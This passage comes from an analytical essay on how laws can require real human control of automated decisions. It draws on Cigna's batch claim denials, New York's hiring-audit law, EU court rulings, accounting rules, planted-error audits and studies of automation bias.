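The insurance case fits the gaming argument much better, because an organisation designed the whole process. Laws and regulations in many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna, one of the largest insurers, used a system called PxDx to compare each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which the company considered it acceptable. If they did not match, the system sent the claim to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal records showed that doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

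That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time for all 300,000 denials. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours.

Former executives said an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests, so it had been cheaper to pay. Denial became worthwhile when doctors could sign without a review. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared, and it estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and rejected the description of doctors denying claims without examining them.

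Whether this broke the law is unsettled. Patients sued in July 2023, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let only part of the case continue. Judge Dale Drozd allowed some plaintiffs to argue that Cigna had breached its duties to them. Mondaq's *Federal Court Refuses to Dismiss Challenge* explains that he did so because the insurance plans stated that a "medical director" must decide what is medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had discretion to use an algorithm for this, and the judge disagreed. The plans' fairly precise wording about who decides therefore helped the patients. But Cigna did have medical directors sign, so the wording helps only if a court asks whether the signer decided anything.

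The patients had more trouble with proof. Cigna produced a statement from one of its medical officers that PxDx denials always come with a separate letter, and that three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter. Those three had no evidence to counter this and lost the claims that depended on PxDx. In its formal reply to the suit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports the same difficulty in other suits, where insurers deny that an algorithm handled the claim. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that by 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs were asking the court to let them represent 3 million people.

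Even a simple audit requires access to the log. The patients had no access, and the figure of 1.2 seconds became public because journalists saw internal records.

### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 doesn't require human control, but it is a good test of how well precise duties produce compliance. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to screen candidates with an automated tool only if the tool was audited for bias within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify the candidates. An inspector could check each of these requirements in minutes.

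Few employers have published audit reports or notices. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count, of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

Much of the explanation is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The city's implementing rules limit it to tools whose output employers rely on alone, weigh more heavily than any other criterion, or use to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law therefore does not cover an employer whose recruiters give their own impression as much weight as the tool's score. It is very hard to check whether recruiters really do this, and an outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether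 the company is breaking the law or exempt from it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance."

Weak enforcement made things worse. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city department that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's announcement, reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), described a department that struggled to spot violations when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, which is when a violation is most likely. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the state's auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 cases of possible non-compliance where the department had found one.

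A rule should give two inspectors the same answer, so a difference of 17 to one is embarrassing, though it may reflect careless checking more than vague text. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists inconsistent handling of complaints and little proactive enforcement among the findings, and notes that the department promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

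An employer can comply fully without changing anything, because the law requires an audit but no particular response to its results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law therefore requires a published document but leaves open the choices that determine whether it means much.

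### Adding a person to escape the law

Employers have stayed outside Local Law 144 by classifying their tools in a certain way. Organizations could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR similarly, by adding a token human to an automated decision. Green (2021) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that any law restricted to "solely" automated decisions, read literally, leaves this loophole open.

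Courts have resisted the idea that token human review is enough. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a subtler arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions. On that view, the decision to refuse her was made by a lender that did not know how the score worked.

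The Court set out three conditions for Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the score, where a lender "draws strongly" on that score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that counting only the lender's final act would risk circumvention of the article and leave a gap in people's protection. They also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

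This is a strong reply to one kind of avoidance, but it has limits. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, stresses that the outcome depended on the factual finding about what lenders do with low scores. The answer could differ for another lender or for a score that counts for less. The reasoning also concerned three parties, with one company producing the score and another refusing the loan. If the benefits agency runs its own tool and its own official signs the decision, a court could well extend the reasoning to a recommendation that officials follow almost every time, but SCHUFA doesn't decide that.

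The ruling also removed some of the precision that made "solely" attractive. An organisation now has to assess how strongly somebody draws on a score, and nobody has set a numerical threshold for "strongly".

In February 2025 the same court ruled on a score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria that had led to the refusal of a mobile phone contract. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. This indirectly helps people challenge token human involvement, because a claimant who knows what drove the score can more easily show that the person who signed added nothing to it.

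### What accountants do with bright lines

Accounting offers closer measurements, because it has had both rules and principles for decades and has professionals whose job is to notice abuse. American lease rules used to be a favourite example. If the payments on a lease were worth at least 90% of the asset's value, the company had to record it much like a purchase, debt included. A company that wanted to keep the debt off its balance sheet could write a lease with payments worth 89%.

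In a survey of such behaviour published in 2002, Mark Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley asked 253 auditors at one of the largest accounting firms to recall clients who had tried to manage their earnings, that is, to shape the reported profit. The auditors described 515 attempts. Where the standard was precise, managers tended to structure transactions around it, as with the 89% lease. Where it was vague, they tended to leave the transaction alone and make a convenient judgement about it. In both cases, auditors were less likely to demand a correction when managers had used the method that suited the standard.

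The survey suggests that replacing rules with principles would not end gaming. However, it relies on what auditors recall, so it misses the attempts that fooled them.

In experiments published in 2011, Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis asked experienced preparers of company accounts to classify a lease. They varied whether the accounting standard was precise or less precise, and whether the company's audit committee, the part of the board that oversees its accounts, was described as strong or weak. Preparers reported less aggressively under the less precise standard. A strong committee made reporting less aggressive under the precise standard but had no detectable effect under the less precise one.

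These results apply quite well to managers who design a review process, as Cigna's did, because they know what the rule requires, have a financial reason to do no more than that and can take legal advice. The results apply badly to an official reading the four-hundredth file of the week, whose failure is closer to the Tempe operator's. A vague standard probably restrains a finance director because auditors, regulators and shareholders' lawyers may later challenge the accounts. Few people are in a position to challenge a benefits refusal, and an agency that expects no challenge has little reason to worry about a requirement for "effective" control.

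### Can a hollow rule be worse than none?

Green's review makes a more serious criticism, that requiring human oversight can do harm. He collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, made up of 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of risk assessment in the United States. He sorted them by their central idea. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely.

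He first finds that the evidence does not support the hopes behind any of these. People defer to automated advice, and when they override it, they often do so in the wrong cases. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

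His second finding is that requiring human oversight then legitimises flawed systems. It reassures legislators and the public that even a poor algorithm is safe to use, and it shifts blame from the people who chose the algorithm to the person using it. His clearest example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that facial recognition hadn't failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

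The first claim is well supported for the tools Green discusses, though he reports exceptions. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's suggestion can help. The second claim is plausible but rests on examples. To show that oversight rules cause governments to adopt bad systems, one would need some idea of what those governments would have done without the rules. Some would have dropped the tool, and others would have used it with no human involved, which is no better for a claimant wrongly refused. The Tempe case gives Green some support from outside government, because Uber relied on having an operator present instead of using other protection that could have stopped the car.

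He also criticizes less precise rules, and finds "meaningful" no better than "solely". He sees a contradiction in every version of the requirement. Governments buy algorithms because algorithms treat everyone the same, then add people because people can make exceptions. A rule that fixes exactly how those people must behave risks removing the flexibility they were added to provide.

### Repairing the five-minute rule

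The five-minute rule uses about 4,170 hours of the benefits agency's staff time a year but guarantees only that each file is open for five minutes. The log would look the same whether reviewers caught all 1,000 wrong refusals or none of them.

The rule still has some value. Without it, the agency could sign all 50,000 refusals in under 17 hours at Cigna's pace. An official who has to spend five minutes on a file anyway has much less reason not to read it. But a determined manager could tell staff to open ten files at once. Each file would still show five minutes, and the total time would fall to 417 hours.

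One repair is an anti-avoidance clause, like those in many tax systems, that disregards any step taken only to satisfy the rule. The ten open files would then not count. The UK's test of "no meaningful human involvement" works in a similar way in data protection law. Such a clause brings back the uncertainty that the rule was meant to remove, but mostly for agencies that are trying to do as little as possible, rather than those that really read their files. The clause works only if somebody can find out about the ten files, and the Cigna plaintiffs' experience shows how hard that is from outside.

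Another fix is to require several proxies at once, so that faking them all takes nearly as much effort as doing the job. After the Tempe crash, Uber went back to two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. The agency might similarly require reviewers to spend five minutes on each file, work on one file at a time, record a provisional decision before seeing the tool's recommendation, and write a reason that cites the file.

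Some proxies for control make decisions worse. According to Green, European and British data protection guidance warns that decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. An official who never overrules a tool that is wrong 2% of the time is clearly not reviewing much. But if the agency had to overrule at least 5% of recommendations, it would make at least 2,500 overrides a year, and at least 1,500 of them would reverse a correct refusal, because only 1,000 refusals would be wrong.

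Random checks are the cheapest remedy and probably the best, provided they are unannounced. Suppose an inspector picks 30 signed refusals and asks the officials to explain each one with the file in hand. If officials had left one file in ten unread, and the inspector could recognise an unread file from the answers, the chance of catching at least one would be about 96%. Uber caught 18 operators with phones even though its checks were infrequent, and the outside review it commissioned after the crash recommended periodic unannounced checks. But New York's department also checked companies and missed most of what the state's auditors found, so inspectors need time and training as much as reviewers do.

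## Can human control be required by its results?

An inspector who asks officials to explain 30 signed refusals is checking whether they read the files. Claimants care whether officials read the files only because reading might get a wrong refusal corrected. Parliament could require that result directly, by making reviewers catch at least 90% of the tool's wrong refusals and leaving the agency to work out how.

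The usual example of outcome-based regulation is an emissions limit. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* explains that a firm must keep its pollution below a certain level but may look for the cheapest way to do it. The benefits agency would likewise be free to ask officials to decide before they see the tool's recommendation, phone claimants, or pay for a second program that looks for mistakes, and then keep whatever worked. This freedom is an advantage for human control because nobody yet knows the best way to review an AI system's output, so a regulator who prescribes a method is guessing.

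Much of the enthusiasm for performance-based regulation rests on theory. In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, May (2004) reviewed the benefits that supporters expected and found that only greater flexibility and possibly lower costs for firms were fairly predictable. Most of the others depended on how a regulator designed and ran the system. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) reached a similar view and argued that this kind of regulation works especially badly where regulators cannot define, measure or monitor performance. Human control is difficult to define, measure and monitor.

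### What is the result of control?

The most obvious result to require is the share of errors that people catch, but "catch" can mean noticing an error or correcting it. *EduPanel* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted errors in the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos, and experts then checked it. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors, but they revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases where the AI was wrong and in 17% of the cases where it was right. Officials at the benefits agency might similarly doubt a refusal and sign it anyway.

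*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the American food benefits programme, treats detection and correction as separate steps. It assumes that an AI tool flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so together they would fix only 64% of the detectable errors. To fix 90%, each step would have to succeed about 95% of the time.

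Another measure is how long people take to intervene. This matters most when harm happens quickly, as in the Tempe crash. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, lists the delay before detection as a useful measurement. A regulator could require the agency to halt a faulty batch within an hour of the first wrong letter, though a fast stop is only good if stopping is the right decision.

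Regulators could also run drills, telling the agency without warning to stop the tool and checking whether the letters stop too. Drills are cheap and the result is clear. But they only test whether people can stop the system when told to, which is easier than recognising that they should. Nuclear regulators have had similar trouble. May reports that inspectors spent about 5,000 hours a year on baseline inspections at a typical American plant with two reactors, but that emergency preparedness was still extremely hard to gauge.

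The measure closest to what legislators want is the harm that remains at the end of the year, such as the number of eligible people who lost their benefits. But this measure reflects the tool's quality as well as the officials' work. An agency could cut wrong refusals from 1,000 to 100 by buying a better tool, even if its officials reviewed none of the tool's decisions.

A target for the catch rate has the opposite problem. Suppose the agency buys a tool that is wrong in 0.2% of cases instead of 2%, and its officials catch only half of the 100 errors. Fifty people would wrongly lose money, compared with 100 under the old tool with officials who caught 90% of errors. The agency would have broken the law even though it had halved the harm. This could easily happen, because people seem to become less watchful as tools improve. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites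 a review of earlier research which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### Planting errors in the queue

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether oversight under Article 14 is effective. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether anyone has told the overseers about automation bias. Or an auditor can watch overseers at work and count how many bad outputs they detect and override. The second method costs much more, but only it measures the share of bad outputs that overseers catch.

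The agency does not know which refusals are wrong, so it cannot count the errors its officials miss. An inspector can estimate how often officials miss errors by planting wrong recommendations. The inspector takes old files of people who clearly qualified, changes the names, makes the tool recommend refusal, and slips the files into the ordinary queue. The inspector then counts how many of these recommendations the officials overrule, and intercepts the remaining refusals before they go out.

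The number of planted errors follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the catch rate that the law demands. If the officials' true catch rate were exactly *p*, and they caught or missed each planted error independently, the chance that they would catch all *n* of them would be *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. The inspector wants the chance of such a lucky streak to be no more than 5%, which gives

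*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*p*),

rounded up. For a 90% catch rate, 28 planted errors are slightly too few and 29 are enough. If the officials catch all 29, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that they catch more than 90% of errors like these.

| Catch rate to show | Wrong cases needed, with no misses | Cases to recheck if the inspector waits for natural errors at a 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | About 1,450 |
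| 95% | 59 | About 2,950 |
| 99% | 299 | About 14,950 |

The last column shows why planting errors is attractive. To find 29 natural errors, someone would have to recheck about 1,450 recommendations more carefully than the officials did. At an hour each, that would take one person most of a working year.

Honest agencies would often fail this test. Officials who catch 95% of errors would miss at least one of the 29, and so fail, about 77% of the time. To pass more often than not, they would need to catch nearly 98%. The inspector can plant more errors and allow some misses. For example, missing only one of 46 errors also shows a 90% catch rate. But the regulator still has to decide whether agencies or claimants should bear the risk of a misleading result.

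The planted errors also have to be rare, because people pay less attention when a system seldom fails. If the inspector spreads 29 planted errors over a year's 50,000 files, the total rises from 1,000 errors to 1,029 and the job barely changes for the officials. If half the files on one morning are wrong, the test mostly measures how officials behave when errors are unusually common.

An official who reverses every refusal would catch all the planted errors, so the inspector must also count false alarms. Suppose the officials performed like the experts in *EduPanel*, who caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of correct outputs. They would overturn 440 wrong refusals and 4,900 correct ones. Applying income rules is easier than judging teaching, so the agency would probably do better. But when only one refusal in 50 is wrong, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

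The choice of planted errors may matter more than their number. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. People probably find it hard to notice missing information too. An official looking at a refusal may see nothing odd if the tool never retrieved the medical report that would have changed the decision. An inspector who plants mostly wrong sums will therefore overestimate how many errors officials catch. Litvak also acknowledges that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

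Some refusals have no agreed right answer to test against. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. They also ask how often a regulator should repeat a test, since a software update or a change of staff could invalidate the old result. The benefits tool still suits such tests fairly well, because it does one narrow job. Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for narrow tools, such as AI-assisted brakes, but expect them to work badly for general-purpose models, because people use those for so many things.

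The method does not work for rare catastrophes. If a failure happens once in a million cases, the agency would need 580 years to see 29 of them. An inspector could simulate the failure, but only after thinking of it, and the worst failures may be ones that nobody has thought of.

### Why override rates mislead

The share of recommendations that officials reject is much easier to measure, and agencies can already get it from any log. But it is very weak evidence of how much control officials have.

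The same override rate can result from good or bad review. Two offices might each override 2% of 50,000 refusals. In one, officials find and reverse all 1,000 wrong refusals. In the other, they reverse 1,000 correct refusals, perhaps because those claimants wrote moving letters, and let all the wrong ones go out. A rate near zero is just as ambiguous, since it could come from an excellent tool or from officials who sign without reading.

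A high override rate can reflect careful officials, a poor tool, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice that deserves trust. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. A regulator who treated overrides as evidence of independent judgement would have counted the crew's mistake as an example of it.

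Their own experiment shows what information is needed to tell good overrides from bad ones. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a military target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. Because the researchers recorded both the first and final answers, they could measure too much trust and too little trust separately. The cadets' trust was better calibrated than that of a comparable sample of the public, and the researchers cautiously link this to military training. The benefits agency's log contains only the final decisions, and nobody knows which were right.

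### What reviewers achieve

A legislator who wants to set a target needs to know what people can manage. The standard reference is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that makes different tasks comparable. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

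The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. Where the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One team used the same design for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews, where the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

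Those experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built an automated meta-analysis that covers only generative systems and uses AI agents to find and read the studies. Its October 2026 results, drawn from 420 papers, show almost the same pattern (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. That comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination, because the researchers pick the better performer after seeing the scores, and luck helps whoever comes out ahead. But the finding has now held for newer technology and an almost entirely new set of studies.

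Most of this research asks whether AI helps people. Regulators of human control need to know whether a person improves on the AI, and experiments with deliberately wrong advice come closest to answering that. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

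Training does not seem to remove the problem. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of training on AI, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors received recommendations with errors planted in three of the cases. They averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other half. Their recommendations for the remaining three cases were sound, so the gap on the faulty ones was probably larger than the gap between these averages.

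*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a later trial of 72 doctors. Some of them received a reminder of the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The plausible range was 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit may be small. Unlike a five-minute rule, an outcome-based law would at least give the agency a reason to try such reminders and ratings.

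Other evidence is more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a medical model's responses. Doctors who oversaw the model usually noticed them, and doctors and model together made fewer errors overall. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who check whether a court can rule against someone who never responded to a lawsuit. With an AI assistant, they were 6.0% more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. These results fit those from the bird photographs, since the reviewers could check the machine's output against a document or their own training.

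In the experiments that come closest to measuring a catch rate, reviewers caught between about a fifth and a half of the errors, so a 90% target looks very ambitious. A legislator could set the target at 45% and publicly accept 550 wrong refusals a year, or set it at 90% and give every agency a strong reason to make the test easier.

The right target also depends on the tool. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A regulator could not have predicted this difference from the accuracy figures, and would have to test each tool with its reviewers.

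### Houses that let in the rain

New Zealand tried outcome-based regulation of house building. A 1986 review had found the old building controls inefficient and costly, and the Building Act 1991 replaced them. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the new code came into force on 1 January 1993, and the government hoped it would encourage innovation and efficiency. The code set objectives, such as protecting people's health and safety, and let builders choose their methods. Developers could choose whether a local council or a private certifier approved the work. The Act did not specify any inspections during construction.

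From the mid-1990s, water began leaking into apartment blocks and expensive houses covered with certain new kinds of cladding. May found reports of up to 18,000 leaking homes. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the financial liability.

The code had gaps, including too little detail on keeping out moisture, but May puts more weight on the people who were supposed to check results. Certifiers often had little training and could not judge whether an unfamiliar cladding would last. Councils that wanted development were reluctant to be strict, and developers could take their plans to whoever was most lenient. Once the scale of the damage became public, several large builders went into receivership and insurers stopped covering certifiers, so the threat of paying for failure later did not protect the owners.

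May gives a good reason to be cautious about blaming the form of the code, which is that similar cladding failed under more prescriptive rules in Vancouver and parts of the United States. Vancouver responded with a moratorium until Canada had updated its code. May concludes that New Zealand's leaks would probably have happened under a prescriptive system too, but that such a system would very likely have caught them before they became a crisis. Official reviews of the crisis still supported the performance-based approach, and *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* reports that the 2004 replacement kept it in a more conservative form.

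A person who is wrongly refused may not find out for years, or ever, just as a homeowner may not know about a leak inside a wall. If the agency only had to answer for errors that came to light, it would answer for few of them. May calls accountability for results the "Achilles' heel" of this form of regulation. He attributes the weakness in New Zealand mainly to a government that didn't want to pay for checking. A government could easily be just as unwilling to pay for tests with planted errors, which need inspectors, realistic files and people qualified to judge the answers.

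### Cars that recognised the test

Measuring the result carefully is not enough if the company knows when it is being measured. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software in certain diesel cars that turned on the full emissions controls only during a test. In normal driving the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software recognised the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running.

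This went on for nearly seven years, although regulators had seen something like it before. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, recall that makers of heavy truck engines did much the same in the 1990s. Their engines met the standard at the speeds and loads used in the test but polluted far more on long highway runs. The manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million after the agency sued them in 1998. The extra pollution may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

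A benefits agency could cheat in a similar way, but much more simply. Planted files might share a date format or lack the usual phone records, and a manager who spotted the pattern could tell staff to look out for it. The inspector can best guard against this by comparing the test results with ordinary work. If officials really catch 95% of errors, only about one signed refusal in a thousand will be wrong, and a careful recheck of 500 would usually find one or none. If it found ten, officials would be catching almost no errors outside the test. The recheck is expensive and needs someone who can recognise a wrong refusal, but it does not have to be frequent.

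Firms can also meet a target without cheating and still defeat its purpose. The Regulatory Review gives the example of child-resistant medicine bottles. American regulators tested only whether children could open them, and manufacturers produced bottles that adults couldn't open easily either. Frustrated adults left the caps off, which put children at more risk. An agency with only a catch rate to meet might hold every claim for six months while officials studied it, and people entitled to money would go without it.

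### Control when nothing goes wrong

Even if all these measurement problems were solved, one could still object that results are the wrong thing to look for. Suppose the agency buys a tool that makes only five wrong refusals a year. The agency dismisses its reviewers, and nobody left on the staff knows how the tool works or how to stop it. This agency would do far better at avoiding harm than one whose officials catch 90% of 1,000 errors, even though it has no human control.

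Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions, tracking and tracing, help explain what is missing. Tracking covers cases that may never arise. If Parliament changed the eligibility rules next year, for example, the tool might go on applying the old ones. Tracing fails too, because nobody at the agency understood the tool well enough to answer for its decisions. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) similarly reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not merely be present. A person can have that ability for years without it producing any result an inspector could count.

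A defender of outcome-based regulation can reply that control matters only because of what it leads to. Nobody would want a reviewer who made decisions worse, and the fake-review experiment suggests that many reviewers would do so. If an eligible claimant is more likely to be paid when no official reviews the file, insisting on an official harms the claimant for the sake of a principle. The defender would say that the agency that cannot stop its tool already has a bad result, because it faces a higher risk of disaster when the rules change. A good outcome measure would include that risk.

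This reply deals with much of the argument from tracking. An inspector can test how a tool would behave after a change in the law by feeding it invented claims under invented rules. Drills and planted errors also put people in situations that might not otherwise arise. But tests cover only the situations an inspector imagines, and estimating the risk of something that has never happened is mostly guesswork. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) makes the related point that it is hard to set a threshold for effective oversight when there is no ground truth for "safe enough". A regulator could therefore reasonably insist on a stop button and someone trained to use it, even if removing them would not worsen any measured result.

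The reply is weaker on tracing. The defender can say that responsibility also improves results, because a manager who might lose a job over wrong refusals will check the tool more carefully. But if responsibility mattered only for its results, an automatic fine on the agency might work just as well, and nobody would need to understand the decisions or answer for them. Some people would accept that. Others think the agency owes a refused claimant an explanation from a person who could have decided otherwise, even if the tool is more accurate than any official.

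European law has elements of both views. Oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act aims to prevent or minimise risks, which fits the case for judging human control by its results. The GDPR's right to human intervention is harder to explain if only accuracy counts. A catch rate cannot settle this disagreement, and an agency could meet any numerical target while nobody was accountable for its wrongful refusals. Legislators who want accountability would have to require it separately.

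## Can organisations be left to design their own human control?

Parliament may not know how officials should review the benefits tool's recommendations, and it may be unable to measure how well they do it. It can still use management-based regulation, which requires the agency to design and document its own review method. This approach relies on the people who run the review system, who know far more about it than legislators do but also have reasons to keep it cheap.

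### From risk analysis to audit

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) classify regulation by the stage at which government steps in. Management duties apply to an organisation's planning, prescriptive rules to its actions, and outcome targets to the results of those actions.

One of their examples is food safety. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) began requiring meat and poultry plants to use a system called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). Each plant charts its production and works out what could contaminate the food at every stage. It then identifies the critical control points, where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It decides how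 often to check the limit and what to do when a check fails, including how to keep the affected food off the market. It must record all this. Inspectors can read the plan and the records, watch the work and take their own samples, but the plant does not need approval in advance.

At the benefits agency, the control points might be when the tool reads a claimant's documents, when the official reviews the file, and when the letter is posted. The agency might set a limit of 60 files per official per day. If an official reviewed 90 in a day, the agency would have to find out why and recheck those refusals before the letters went out.

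Some laws of this kind require only some of the steps. Massachusetts has required factories since 1989 to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, but it does not require them to carry out the plans. Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to show when requiring only a plan is enough. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the amount a firm gains or loses by carrying out its plan. The firm learns *M* only by planning, so beforehand it has to rely on the expected value, E(*M*). Without a legal requirement, it will plan if E(*M*) is greater than *C*, and it will carry out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive.

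If a firm thinks planning is too expensive but the plan would pay for itself, the government only has to enforce the planning. The Massachusetts law depends on this, because a factory that studies its chemicals may find waste that it is glad to cut. If the firm would plan anyway but the plan proves costly, the government has to make the firm carry it out. Enforcing only the carrying out of plans can backfire. In one of their examples, a firm has a 10% chance of discovering a saving of $1 million, so planning is worth $100,000 to it on average. If there is also a 10% chance of discovering a $2 million expense that the government would force on it, planning loses the firm $100,000 on average, so it is better off not planning.

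The benefits agency probably lacks both incentives. A careful study of its reviewers costs money and may well recommend hiring more of them, while each wrong refusal that nobody notices saves the agency a payment. Coglianese and Lazer think lacking both is probably the most common case. It is also the hardest for a regulator, who has to judge both the plan and what the organisation does with it.

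### Why human control seems to fit

Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based regulation when the regulated organisations differ from one another or change quickly, so that no single method suits them all, and government would also find it difficult or expensive to measure results. An outcome target is workable if results are easy to measure, and a prescriptive rule is workable if organisations are alike and stable.

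Human control of AI seems to meet both conditions. A benefits office, a hospital ward and a laboratory that trains AI models need different kinds of supervision, and each may have to change it when a new version of the software arrives. Results are hard to measure because some errors go unnoticed and the worst failures are too rare to yield useful statistics.

The two conditions fit particular uses less well. Comparing two faces is much the same job in any stadium, so one rule requiring two people to do it can cover every stadium. At the benefits agency, an inspector can measure results at least roughly by planting errors. Coglianese and Lazer allow for this, saying that a regulator can apply the conditions separately to each part of a problem.

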